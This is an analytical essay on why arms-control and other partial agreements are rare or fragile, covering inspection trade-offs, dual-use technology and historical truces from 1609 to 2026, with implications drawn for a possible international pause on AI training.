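Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the fear of secret cheating only partly explains why states seldom limit their arms. A government could dispel that fear by giving inspectors enough access to catch any violation at once, which would cost very little compared with an arms race. They conclude that governments refuse because the inspectors would learn too much.

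In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm and the other watches it. The watching state must see enough to make cheating unprofitable, which they call the transparency requirement. But under the security requirement, it must not learn so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own arms than to keep the deal.

Suppose southern inspectors must visit the northern harbour at least four nights a week to deter cheating. On each visit they also see where the boats are moored and when the watchmen sleep. If they need six visits a week to learn enough for a profitable raid, four or five will suit both fleets. But if they need only three, any schedule that deters cheating also teaches them enough for a raid. The southern fleet cannot credibly promise not to raid, so the fleets race even though both would prefer a deal.

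States can avoid the problem when spies, satellites and newspapers reveal enough without inspectors. If inspection were necessary but revealed nothing except compliance, then in the model the two states would always make a deal, however tempting cheating was and however slowly the watching state could respond. Without a deal, the watching state would face the same build-up and respond just as slowly, so trying one would leave it no worse off. This argument is less convincing for a moratorium, because a state that has stopped work and sent its staff home will respond more slowly than one that kept working. The model also leaves out the bargaining over terms that Fearon studied.

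In Coe and Vaynman's most striking case, Iraq had suspended its programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The office that hid those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were big enough to conceal weapons work. Inspectors could not rule out cheating without learning how he protected himself. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

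Governments also oppose inspections to hide weakness. Britain opposed inspections of its forces in the early 1930s partly because its stocks of some war materials had fallen to what the Admiralty called a "dangerously low level". Inspections would have shown France, which relied on a British guarantee against German attack, how little that guarantee was worth.

The INF Treaty negotiations show how changing the inspection procedure can help. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not accept the same inspections itself. In the later talks it proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. This comparison is good evidence because the two sides and the missiles were the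 same in both rounds. But the Soviet Union also became less secretive between the rounds, so the new procedure may not be the only reason the later talks succeeded.

The three rivalries that Coe and Vaynman examine account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The documents they cite show that officials worried about what inspectors would see, but a government that doesn't want a deal for other reasons can always say that it has secrets to protect. The evidence for the theory is therefore strongest where officials raised the worry in private, as the British did.

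Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector could disclose only whether a state was complying. Both sides would have to trust it to report violations and keep everything else secret. Joint experiments can also help. Egel and Vaynman describe how American and Soviet tests of instruments for monitoring nuclear explosions changed both governments' views of what the instruments could detect.

### Telling civilian and military uses apart

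Inspection is harder for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies on two measures, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on whether military and civilian products differ physically, whether they are developed and deployed differently, and how quickly an owner could convert one into the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it tends to be higher when each additional use costs little. Inspectors must see more when distinguishability is poor, and what they see reveals more about unrelated military and civilian activities when integration is high.

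| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range ballistic missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with little or no intrusive inspection |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner a "dead zone". Nuclear technology falls outside it because a visitor to a reactor learns little about a country's tanks or factories. The pattern is clear, but they already knew the history of arms control when they rated the technologies. Someone who knows that a treaty on warships succeeded may judge warships easier to distinguish from merchant vessels.

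By these measures AI belongs in the dead zone. A trained model is a file, and nobody outside a data centre can tell whether its chips are serving customers or training a military system. Civilian and military developers use much the same chips, data and training methods. They can also quickly convert a finished general model to a military task by post-training it, without repeating pre-training. AI is highly integrated because the same model can write software, answer customers and sort intelligence reports, and each further use costs little beyond the computing. An inspector with full access to a data centre might see trade secrets and customers' data as well as military work.

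An AI pause might avoid part of the problem by covering work regardless of its purpose. Coe and Vaynman point out that the powers of the 1920s and 1930s could in principle have banned all mechanised vehicles, civilian as well as military. They could then have checked compliance without having to tell trucks from the beginnings of an army, but they would have had to give up trucks. A limit on every training run above a certain size, whoever runs it, would work the same way and would also sacrifice civilian benefits. Inspectors would still need to tell a forbidden training run from permitted inference on the same chips.

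In the pause that Gan models, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, developers would train only in audited clusters, and governments would make research transparent. His monitoring cost covers only the resources that inspection uses and, as he notes, leaves out the loss of security that Coe and Vaynman describe. For AI, that loss could outweigh the resources used, because open research would help a rival catch up even if everyone complied.

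### Limits on what is easy to see

Displacement and the inspection problem reinforce each other. Rivals tend to limit things that are large, slow to build and hard to hide, because these are easy to inspect, and competition then moves to activities that are harder to observe. Coe and Vaynman explain the interwar naval treaties this way. A battleship took years to build, usually in an open yard, so the powers could limit battleships without inspectors. They reached no agreement on land or air forces. Shipbuilders turned to cruisers after 1922, and the superpowers similarly put more warheads on each missile after 1972.

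Cartels follow the same pattern. Steen and Sørgard argue that firms tend to collude on price because they can see a rival's price and match it quickly. Research spending is harder to observe, so a firm cannot be sure that its rivals are holding back. They cite a study of cartels that the European Commission fined between 1983 and 2004, which found that members' research spending rose significantly during the cartel years.

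Rivals can respond to displacement by extending the agreement to cover the substitute. If the substitute is less visible than the activity it replaced, this requires more intrusive inspection, which they may have good reason to refuse. Each extension is therefore likely to be harder to negotiate than the last. As more of the competition moves out of sight, each side also knows less about the other's strength and is more likely to misjudge it.

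If a pause limited large training runs, AI developers would probably put more work into better algorithms and data. They could also keep accumulating chips. A small team can test an idea for a better algorithm with far fewer chips and much less electricity than a large run needs. To police that research, inspectors would have to read code and question researchers, and they would learn the secrets that developers most want to keep. No international limit on training compute exists yet, so the shift towards algorithms and data is a prediction based on theory and on other industries.

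### When displacement is a gain

Displacement can still leave the world better off. In the contest, each fleet spends 25 whether it uses large boats or beach nets, but the nets catch half as many fish for the money. If the aim was to save cod, the ban has succeeded, though the fleets spend as much as before. Whether a ban helps depends on how much harm each unit of spending on the substitute does. If beach nets killed more young cod for the same money, the ban would make things worse.

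Outsiders can also gain from the competition that remains. Brod and Shivakumar (1999), in *Advantageous Semi-Collusion*, studied firms that restrict output together but compete in research, where each firm's discoveries partly benefit the others. Such an agreement can leave firms and consumers both better off or both worse off. Similar spillovers in AI would benefit everyone if the research made models safer, but would spread the danger if it made dangerous models cheaper.

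A slower substitute also gives each side more time to respond to the other's progress. If a pause on large training runs left only a method that took two years to produce the same advance, a side that was falling behind would have longer to notice and react. This advantage disappears if rivals can't detect the slow method, because they might learn of the advance only when it was complete.

Negotiators can try to influence where the competition goes. Rivals will choose the most effective means still open to them, so an agreement does better if it leaves them one that is reasonably effective, safe and easy to observe. The skippers could ban large boats and leave small ones free to fish by daylight, when the whole harbour can watch them. If they banned the small boats too, the crews might turn to nets at night.

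## Historical cases: truces and moratoria that left trade or access open

In theory, a partial agreement is most likely to break down when the activity it stops is also a way to win the underlying dispute, or when the competition can easily move elsewhere. Governments have often signed partial agreements over trade routes, animals and markets. Five of them, spread over four centuries, had very different outcomes. In two cases, the same rivals later signed a second agreement that settled access, which allows a rough comparison with the first.

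### The Twelve Years' Truce

By 1609 the Dutch Republic, a union of northern provinces that had rebelled against the Spanish crown, had been at war with Spain for about forty years. On 9 April its representatives signed a twelve-year truce at Antwerp with the rulers of the southern Netherlands, and Philip III of Spain ratified it in July. According to Lesaffer's *Introduction* to a book on the truce (2014), the treaty's wording implied that Spain recognised the provinces as free states, if only temporarily.

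The truce did not decide who could trade in the Indies. Spain and Portugal, which then shared a king, claimed a monopoly there, and Dutch merchants had been breaking it since the 1590s. The negotiators first hoped for a full peace but gave up on it in 1608, after stormy discussions described in Motley's *History of the United Netherlands, 1608(a)*. The Indies trade was one of the main obstacles.

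The truce avoided the problem by leaving out the word "Indies". Its fourth article barred the Dutch from King Philip's possessions outside Europe unless he gave permission, but let them trade with other overseas rulers who allowed it. John Lothrop Motley, a nineteenth-century American who admired the Dutch, says in *History of The United Netherlands, 1609* that Spain forbade its commissioners to name the Indies in writing. They would instead promise orally that the king would not interfere with Dutch trade there during the truce. Philip could therefore tell his Portuguese subjects that he had conceded nothing in writing.

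This trade was hard to separate from the war. *Wars Overseas* describes a 1598 expedition against the Portuguese-held island of Príncipe that served both a merchant's business and the Republic's campaign against its enemy's empire. A fort in the Spice Islands also earned money and weakened the Spanish king, so a side that held back during the truce would weaken its position in the wider conflict.

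The truce mostly held in Europe but not overseas. Spanish and Dutch armies both occupied towns in the disputed German duchies of Jülich and Cleves in 1614 but avoided fighting each other. Overseas, a Dutch fleet defeated a Spanish squadron off Peru in 1615, and a Spanish fleet defeated the Dutch near Manila in 1617. The Dutch East India Company strengthened its hold on the spice trade during these years. Dutch leaders had shelved plans for a similar company in the Americas while they negotiated the truce, and they chartered it in June 1621, two months after the truce expired.

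Spain offered to renew the truce if the Dutch left the Indies, reopened the river Scheldt to Antwerp's shipping and let Catholics worship in public. The Dutch refused, and the war resumed.

Jonathan Israel, a historian of the Dutch Republic, gives most weight to trade. He argues that Spanish ministers concluded the truce had let the Dutch take more overseas than Spain had saved by not fighting in the Netherlands.

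Other historians emphasise domestic politics. Johan van Oldenbarnevelt, who had pushed the truce through on the Dutch side, lost a struggle over religion to Prince Maurice, the army's commander, and a court had him beheaded in 1619. In Madrid the Duke of Lerma, who had favoured peace, fell from power in 1618, and the ministers who replaced him cared more about Spain's reputation. Spain had also joined a new war in Germany, and its first campaigns there went well. These events help explain why neither government tried very hard to renew the truce, but they explain less about Spain's demands, since two of its three conditions concerned access to trade.

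Spain and the Dutch Republic made a lasting peace at Munster in 1648. Lesaffer notes that the treaty's text was largely copied from the truce but, unlike the truce, covered the Indies. According to *De Zeventiende Eeuw. Jaargang 13*, a Dutch journal volume on the seventeenth century, Spain accepted the Dutch conquests on the understanding that the Dutch would not extend their trade beyond its existing limits, and Spain kept the Philippines and its monopoly of trade with its American colonies. The two countries did not go back to war over the Indies, and by the 1670s they were allies against France.

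The quarrel over the Indies had become much smaller before it was settled. Portugal had broken away from Spain in 1640, so many of the Asian forts and ports that the Dutch were attacking no longer belonged to the Spanish king. He also needed his armies for a war with France. These changes could also explain the different outcome, so the similarity of the text is weaker evidence than it seems that settling access was the cause.

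### North Pacific fur seals

Northern fur seals spend most of the year at sea and come ashore to breed on a few islands. The most important are the Pribilofs, which the United States acquired with Alaska in 1867. The American government leased out the right to kill seals there and, according to NOAA's *North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911*, received substantial royalties from the skins. In 1872 it sent an artist and naturalist, Henry Wood Elliott, to work out the most profitable harvest the herd could sustain.

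In the 1880s, Canadian schooners sailing under the British flag began to hunt the seals at sea, a practice called pelagic sealing. Hunters on land could pick out young males that the herd did not need for breeding, but hunters at sea killed many nursing mothers, whose pups then starved on the islands. Many of the seals shot at sea also sank before the hunters could recover them. Each skin taken at sea therefore reduced the herd much more than a skin taken on land.

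The United States seized several British vessels, and in June 1891 the two governments agreed to limit sealing temporarily. Britain would keep its sealers out of the eastern Bering Sea until the following May, and the Americans would take no more than 7,500 seals on the islands. They renewed the agreement in 1892 while arbitrators in Paris considered whether the United States had any right to police sealing on the high seas. The sealers kept hunting elsewhere in the North Pacific, where they could catch many of the same seals on migration, and some moved to the waters around the Russian islands where seals bred.

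In 1893 the arbitrators ruled that the United States had no such jurisdiction, as the journal article *North Pacific Sealing Convention* recounts. They also banned sealing within 60 miles of the Pribilofs and set a closed season from May to July. These rules were too weak to protect the herd, and pelagic sealers took about 60,000 skins in 1894. The rules also applied only to British and American ships. The United States tried to persuade Japan and Russia to adopt them, and in 1897 it banned its own citizens from pelagic sealing. Japanese schooners began arriving in the eastern Bering Sea around 1900 and could legally hunt to within three miles of the islands. The herd, which had probably numbered about two million in 1867, fell to roughly 200,000 by 1912.

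The arbitration had settled who could legally police the sea, but the hunters still had no reason to stop. In July 1911 Britain, Japan, Russia and the United States agreed to ban pelagic sealing across most of the North Pacific. To compensate for the ban, they would share the skins that the three countries with breeding islands continued to take on land.

| Skins taken on | Owner's share | Shares of the others |
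|---|---|---|
| American islands | 70% | Canada 15%, Japan 15% |
| Russian islands | 70% | Canada 15%, Japan 15% |
| Japanese islands | 70% | Canada 10%, Russia 10%, United States 10% |

If the Americans took 10,000 skins in a year, Canada and Japan would each receive 1,500 without sending out a ship. The United States also advanced Britain and Japan $200,000 each, which it would recover from their later shares. Under the *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals*, it owed each of them $10,000 in any year when it allowed no killing except for the islanders' own needs. The official American text, *International Convention—Fur Seals* (1911), also commits the United States, Japan and Russia to patrol the waters and closes the parties' ports to pelagic sealers.

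Pelagic sealing wasted so many animals that the United States could give away 30 percent of its harvest as a side payment and still come out ahead if the ban let the herd recover. The shares also gave Canada and Japan a reason to keep the agreement after signing, since a larger herd would mean more skins for them too.

The herd grew to about 1.5 million by the 1940s. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1940, arguing that the seals were damaging its fisheries, and left the following year. In 1957, Japan and the remaining parties signed the Interim Convention on Conservation of North Pacific Fur Seals, which again banned pelagic sealing except for research. The convention lapsed in 1984.

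Historians usually credit the 1911 convention with saving the herd, and few episodes come closer to a before-and-after test of settling access. But the shares were only one of several changes:

- The ban covered four countries and most of the seals' range, while the rules of 1893 covered two countries and only part of the range.
- The United States stopped commercial killing on its own islands for five years from 1912.
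- The sealing fleets had shrunk as the seals became scarce, so their owners had less to give up.

The herd recovered because people stopped killing females at sea, and it would have recovered just as well if Canada and Japan had agreed to stop without payment. The payments help explain why they agreed. The United States had sought wider restrictions for eighteen years without success, and it got them when it offered the sealing countries a share. It is unclear whether the same offer would have worked in 1893, when the catch was far larger and the owners would have wanted more for it.

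### The whaling moratorium

In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission, whose members then included most of the main whaling countries, voted 25 to 7 to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season, with a review by 1990. The decision did not settle whether the moratorium was meant to let whales recover so that hunting could resume or to end commercial whaling for good. Governments disagreed about this, but enough on each side voted for the moratorium that it passed.

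The International Whaling Commission's rules let a country exempt itself from a decision by objecting in time. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the moratorium on commercial whaling. The United States threatened to cut Japanese boats' access to American fishing grounds, and Japan withdrew its objection and stopped commercial whaling in 1988. Norway kept its objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the commission in 1992, rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to the moratorium, and resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

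Japan also used an exemption for research. The whaling convention lets any member issue permits to kill whales for scientific purposes. It also requires permit holders to process the carcasses as far as practicable, so the meat could be sold. From the 1987–88 season, Japanese ships hunted in the Antarctic under such permits. Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2014 that the permits for the programme then running were not for purposes of scientific research. Japan cancelled that programme and began another with a smaller catch.

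In September 2018 the International Whaling Commission rejected a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling again. Japan announced its departure that December, left at the end of June 2019 and began commercial whaling in its own waters the next day.

Catches then fell. In its last years as a member, Japan had planned to take more than 600 whales a year under research permits, about half of them in the Antarctic. Since leaving, it has taken about 300 a year. It gave up the Antarctic hunt because the research exemption applies only to members. The hunt was also expensive, the main factory ship was old, and Japanese people ate far less whale meat than before. The decline is only partly reassuring, because Japan added fin whales, a much larger species, to its commercial hunt in 2024.

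Commercial whalers killed more than 10,000 whales a year worldwide in the early 1980s. Since 1990, the yearly catch under objections, reservations, research permits and Japan's own quotas has stayed below 2,000. The moratorium did not cause all of this fall. Whalers had already destroyed many of the stocks they depended on, cheaper products had replaced whale oil, and the commission had been lowering its limits for years. Some species already had protection, including humpbacks in the southern hemisphere, which had been off limits since 1963.

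Whether the whaling moratorium failed when Japan left depends on its purpose. If it was meant to get every whaling country to accept common rules, Japan's departure was a serious failure, and Norway and Iceland had already undermined that aim as members. For governments that wanted fewer whales killed, especially in the Antarctic, the moratorium succeeded. Countries that had voted for a temporary stop might say it failed long before 2019, because the promised review never led to new catch limits.

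Japan's departure did not cause a general return to whaling because most members had no whaling fleets. Australia could not retaliate by hunting whales and would not have wanted to. It went to court instead, and the United States used access to its fishing grounds as leverage. An AI pause would probably be more fragile because, if one leading developer resumed, its competitors would have both the means and a strong commercial reason to follow.

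### The Airbus-Boeing tariff truce

In 2004 the United States complained to the World Trade Organization that Europe was illegally subsidizing Airbus, and the European Union responded with a complaint about subsidies to Boeing. Each side won in part, then put tariffs on the other's exports, including many unrelated to aircraft. According to Euronews (2026), the duties affected $11.5 billion of trade, including wine, spirits, cheese and tobacco.

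The two sides suspended these tariffs for four months in March 2021 and in June agreed to extend the suspension for five years. *Suspension of Action* (2021), a notice from the Office of the United States Trade Representative, contains the American part and also covers a parallel understanding with Britain. In *Statement by President Joseph R. Biden, Jr. on Agreement* (2021), Biden added that the two sides would work together against Chinese practices that gave China's aircraft makers an unfair advantage.

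They did not settle which of their subsidies had been unfair or what either should do about them. They promised that future financing for aircraft makers would be on market terms, but could still disagree about whether a particular loan met that standard.

The truce survived the much larger conflict over President Trump's 2025 tariffs. That conflict ended in a separate deal that set a 15 percent tariff on European goods, and neither side brought back the aircraft duties. In June 2026, a month before the truce was due to expire, Euronews reported that nobody had announced an extension. A European Commission spokesman said only that discussions were continuing.

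The EU then suspended its tariffs again, this time without an end date. The suspension, set out in *Rozporządzenie wykonawcze Komisji (UE) 2026/1549* (2026), took effect on 11 July, the day after the old one ran out. The European Commission explained that the United States had not reimposed its own measures and that the facts and law behind the dispute had not materially changed. It also promised to keep the suspension under review. A Reuters report carried by GDN Online describes the truce as extended indefinitely, with both sides drawing back from a renewed trade war.

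The US government was considering separate tariffs on aircraft at the time. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. holds off new tariffs on commercial aircraft imports* (2026) reports that Trump signed a proclamation on 9 July that held off on imposing them after an investigation. Travel Extra's *US Government imposes 180 day pause on aircraft import tariffs* (2026) adds that the proclamation allowed 180 days for negotiations. The aircraft makers avoided two sets of tariffs in the same week, one of them only temporarily.

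A new dispute had already begun over European loans to Airbus. On 29 June the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's lending arm, announced a €3 billion package for the company, the bank's largest corporate loan ever. The bank had signed a first loan of €1 billion, and the money would support research and development in commercial and defence aviation (EIB, 2026). Boeing wrote to Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, to ask for a full account of the terms. It pointed out that the loans would run to 2030, when Airbus has said it plans to begin developing a successor to its best-selling family of jets.

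Boeing also complained that the announcement came four days after the EU had decided to extend the truce. Greer repeated the point in October, saying the bank made the loan almost immediately after the extension, according to RTTNews' *US-EU Trade Deal At Risk Over EIB Loan To Airbus* (2026). But the order of events is less clear, because the formal regulation is dated 6 July, a week after the bank's announcement. Washington had a few days to object to the loan as a breach before the old suspension ended, though it might not have known enough about the loan to do so.

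Greer still had no details in October, and he warned that the loan could violate the 2021 terms. USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* had already listed it in July among wider grievances, alongside European fines on Google. The EIB insists that it is a normal loan with interest. Its vice-president, Marek Mora, said in an interview for TASR's *Mora* on 16 November that he knew of no lawsuit or formal step by the Americans. He thought their complaint had more to do with the mood before the US elections. The next day, Deutsche Welle's *US challenges Airbus €3 billion EIB financing* (2026) still described the financing as disputed.

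The truce has lasted beyond its original five-year term, but the underlying dispute is still unsettled. It is now about whether Airbus has received a subsidy in a form that the truce was supposed to exclude. If it has, open support has been displaced by support through a bank. Publishing the interest rate and other terms would help settle this, and the 2021 agreement called for an "open and transparent process".

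It is too early for historians to say why the truce has held. The two sides have a common competitor in China, and the old tariffs hurt winemakers and distillers who had no part in the dispute. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce* that breaking it could also end the wider trade deal, which could lead to a 30 percent American tariff and European retaliation against more than $100 billion of US goods. That risk may restrain both governments, but it also means that a quarrel over one loan could disrupt trade in many other products. Marc Busch of Georgetown University told Rogelberg that Europe would not back down because Airbus is too important to it.

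### A ban before there was anything to catch

The central Arctic Ocean includes about 2.8 million square kilometres of high seas, which belong to no country. Thick ice long kept fishing boats out, but it is melting, and commercial fish may move north. In October 2018 the European Union and nine countries, including China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, signed an agreement to keep their vessels from fishing there commercially. The agreement entered into force in June 2021 and runs for an initial sixteen years.

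No party had to give up fishing under the agreement, because none had started. The parties did not decide how to divide a fishery if one later became possible, or settle their overlapping claims to the seabed. They are using the time for a joint research programme on what lives under the ice. The agreement allows limited exploratory fishing under common rules, which would give a determined party one way to gain experience before the others.

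In the 1980s, fleets from several countries gathered to catch pollock in the Donut Hole, a patch of high seas in the middle of the Bering Sea. They caught well over a million tonnes in 1989 and almost nothing by 1992. The countries found it easy to agree only once few pollock were left. They suspended fishing in 1993 and signed a convention the following year, but the stock has never recovered enough for them to reopen the fishery.

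Agreement on Arctic fishing was easy because the area did not yet have a known stock worth the cost of reaching it. No government had to buy out its boats or tell a fishing port to close, and cheating would have gained little. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 interrupted much other Arctic cooperation but did not end the agreement, and the parties held their first formal conference that November.

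This record is little evidence of how well the agreement will work if someone finds a valuable stock. The temptation to fish would then rise sharply, and the parties would have to bargain over shares for the first time. They would at least know more about the fish than the Bering Sea fleets did, and none of them would have a large Arctic fleet to protect. AI developers can no longer make this kind of agreement about large training runs, because they already have the chips, staff and customers, but they might still make one about something nobody has built yet.

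### Who has to act for the agreement to end

The agreements also differed in what would happen if the parties reached no further agreement, which may matter as much as how intense their rivalry was.

| Agreement | Question left open | If the parties agreed on nothing further |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve Years' Truce, 1609 | Trade with the Indies | The truce would end in 1621 |
| Bering Sea stop, 1891 | Who could police sealing at sea | The stop would end the next May |
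| Fur seal convention, 1911 | None over shares of the skins | It would continue after fifteen years until a party gave notice |
| Whaling moratorium, 1982 | Whether commercial whaling should return | Catch limits would stay at zero |
| Aircraft tariff truce, 2021 | Which subsidies were fair | The suspension would end in July 2026 |
| Central Arctic Ocean agreement, 2018 | Who could fish there later | It would renew for five years at a time unless a party objected |

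The International Whaling Commission needs a three-quarters majority to change the whaling limits, and neither camp has had one for decades, so the moratorium stays in place. Spain and the Dutch also failed to agree, but their truce had an end date, and they returned to war when it expired in 1621. The EU's earlier suspension of its aircraft tariffs would also have ended without a decision to extend it. In 2026 the EU suspended the tariffs without an end date, so they now stay off unless it decides to restore them.

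An open-ended agreement also has no known end date to weaken the reason to comply. But governments choose these rules when they sign, and they probably accept an open-ended stop mostly when they expect to be able to tolerate it. Philip III would hardly have signed a permanent truce that left the Dutch in the Indies. Lenient exit terms can also make governments more willing to agree. Japan might never have withdrawn its objection to the whaling moratorium in the 1980s if it had been unable to hunt whales for research or leave the commission later.

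### What chosen cases can support

Historians remember these agreements partly because of how they ended. Writers cite the return to war in 1621 and the recovery of the seals to support opposite views of what limited agreements can do.

Choosing cases by their outcome can suggest a pattern where none exists. Suppose rivals sign 100 partial agreements, 90 of which leave access open and 10 of which settle it. Half of each group fails, so settling access makes no difference. A historian who studied only the 50 failures would find that 45 of them, or 90 percent, had left access open, and might conclude that this was why they failed. Studying the 50 successes as well would show that 90 percent of them had also left access open.

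A single case can still disprove a general claim. The whaling moratorium has lasted four decades with its central question unanswered, so an unsettled dispute does not always end an agreement quickly. The Paris award of 1893 shows that competition can continue after a legal ruling on the dispute. Cases can also show how an outcome came about. The American search for a sealing treaty before 1911 and Spain's conditions of 1621 are evidence of what those governments wanted, which a table of start and end dates would not include.

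Comparing the same rivals before and after a settlement is better than comparing the fur seal case with the aircraft case, because fewer other things differ. The fur seal and Dutch cases both suggest that settling access helps an agreement last, but in each the parties had less to give up by the time they settled. The sealing fleets had shrunk, and Portugal had left the Spanish crown. The lower stakes may therefore have produced both the settlement and the lasting agreement.

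These cases don't show how likely a new agreement is to hold. To estimate that, researchers would need a list of agreements compiled without regard to how they ended. If two ports kept a closed season for thirty years without incident, few people would write about it, so such agreements could be common and still be almost absent from the historical record.

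## Historical cases: arms limits that left strategic rivalry open

Limits on weapons are a harder test of partial agreements than limits on sealing or tariffs, because winning the unsettled dispute may require the very weapons a government has given up. Such limits have lasted for widely different periods, although theory predicts that they will fail quickly. An unwritten halt to nuclear testing lasted less than three years, the naval treaties between the world wars lasted almost fifteen, and an 1817 exchange of notes limiting gunboats on the Great Lakes is still in force.

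### The naval treaties of 1922, 1930 and 1936

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships they could barely afford. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three navies scrap 66 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), some still under construction. The conference adopted most of his plan. The treaty of February 1922, which France and Italy also signed, halted the building of capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and fixed the three largest fleets at a ratio of 5:5:3. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the halt to the end of 1936 and limited smaller ships.

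| Limit in tons | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |
| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 |
| Heavy cruisers (1930) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Light cruisers (1930) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

The powers had not settled who would dominate China and the western Pacific. On the day they signed the naval treaty, they signed another promising to respect China's independence and give all countries equal access to its trade. The second treaty had no means of enforcement, and Japan kept a railway, a leased port and troops in Manchuria.

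Japan's navy wanted 70 percent of American strength but got 60. Its planners had calculated that an attacking fleet needed to be 1.5 times as strong as the defender. At 70 percent, the American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's, slightly too small to attack, while at 60 percent it would be 1.67 times as large. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams during the conference, so Hughes knew that Japan would accept 60 percent if he held firm. The ban on new Pacific fortifications partly compensated Japan for the lower ratio. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes the combination of fewer battleships and fewer fortified bases as an attempt to favour defence over attack in the Pacific.

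The competition moved to cruisers within months. The 1922 treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could build, and the largest permitted cruiser soon became the standard. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to agree on numbers. After the 1930 treaty limited heavy cruisers, Japan designed "light" cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, which it later replaced with 8-inch guns. The United States responded by building light cruisers that also carried fifteen guns. Both countries also converted the hulls of cancelled capital ships into aircraft carriers. Two of these, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

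On 29 December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and this ended the treaty for every party two years later. Japan demanded the same upper limit for all the main navies and walked out of the next London conference when the others refused. The treaty that the United States, Britain and France signed in March 1936 still limited the size of ships but no longer limited their number. By 1938 the three had raised their limit for battleships from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. Japan was already building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons.

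The timing is consistent with Japan's claims in China being the reason it abandoned naval limits. Japan accepted the 1930 treaty before its army seized Manchuria in September 1931, and gave notice of withdrawal from the limits afterwards. In between, the United States refused to recognise the conquest, the League of Nations condemned it, and Japan announced that it would leave the League. To many Japanese officers, the naval ratio now looked like an American veto over Japan's actions in China.

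But the navy's objections predated the Manchurian crisis. Kato Kanji, an admiral who advised the Japanese delegation in Washington, opposed the 60 percent ratio in 1921 and fought the London treaty as head of the naval staff in 1930. Moderate admirals and civilian ministers overruled him both times, but then lost the power to do so. A nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi weeks after he secured ratification of the London treaty, and Hamaguchi died the next year. Naval officers murdered Prime Minister Inukai in 1932, and the navy minister then retired the leading admirals who favoured the treaties. Sadao Asada, a historian of the Japanese navy, centres his account on this struggle within the service.

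Technology explains less. Aircraft and submarines were making the ratio of battleships a poorer measure of strength, and the old battleships were due for replacement after 1936, but Britain and the United States faced the same changes and wanted to keep the limits. American shipbuilding probably mattered more. Congress had left much of the American quota unfilled while Japan built close to its own limits. A law of March 1934 authorised the United States to fill its quota, so Japan's actual strength relative to the United States was about to fall under the same treaty.

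China and domestic politics are hard to separate as explanations, because the conquest of Manchuria made the officers who opposed the treaties more popular and the moderates more vulnerable. The unsettled dispute over China seems to have ended the naval limits by changing who governed Japan. The moderates had correctly argued that Japan would lose an unlimited naval race with the United States, whose economy was much larger. In July 1940 Congress authorised a 70 percent expansion of the American fleet. From then on, Japanese planners could see their relative strength falling each year. This is one reason their government chose to fight in 1941, much as Powell's model of a declining power would predict.

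### The test stop of 1958 and the treaty of 1963

On 31 October 1958, American, British and Soviet diplomats met in Geneva to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests, and their governments agreed to stop testing while they talked. The moratorium covered every kind of test but rested only on a public statement from each government, with no treaty text or inspectors. All three had hurried to test beforehand, with 116 explosions in 1958, and the Soviet Union conducted two more in early November before it stopped.

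The nuclear testing moratorium did not address the wider arms race or the status of Berlin, and it left the Soviet Union with fewer than half as many tests as the United States. Both sides went on building missiles. At Los Alamos, American weapons scientists ran a few dozen secret experiments that each released less nuclear energy than a pound of explosive, little enough for the government to decide that they were not tests. France, which had not agreed to stop testing, exploded its first nuclear bomb in the Sahara in February 1960.

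Khrushchev told his weapons scientists in July 1961 that testing would resume. The physicist Andrei Sakharov passed him a note arguing against it, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the others. The Soviet Union set off the first explosion on 1 September and more than fifty others before the end of the year, including one of about 50 megatons, the largest ever. The United States resumed testing underground within two weeks but was not ready to test in the atmosphere until April 1962. The nuclear powers carried out 178 tests in 1962, more than in any other year.

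Historians usually explain the Soviet decision to resume testing by the crisis over Berlin, where East Germany began building the Wall in August 1961, and by pressure from Soviet designers who had new weapons to try. Moscow itself blamed the French tests, which it said benefited all of NATO. The Soviets resumed openly, so poor inspection does not explain why the moratorium ended, but the Americans did miss the preparations. Khrushchev could plan a long test series in secret while the American test organisation ran down, which gave him a lead of almost eight months in atmospheric testing. In March 1962 Kennedy said that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

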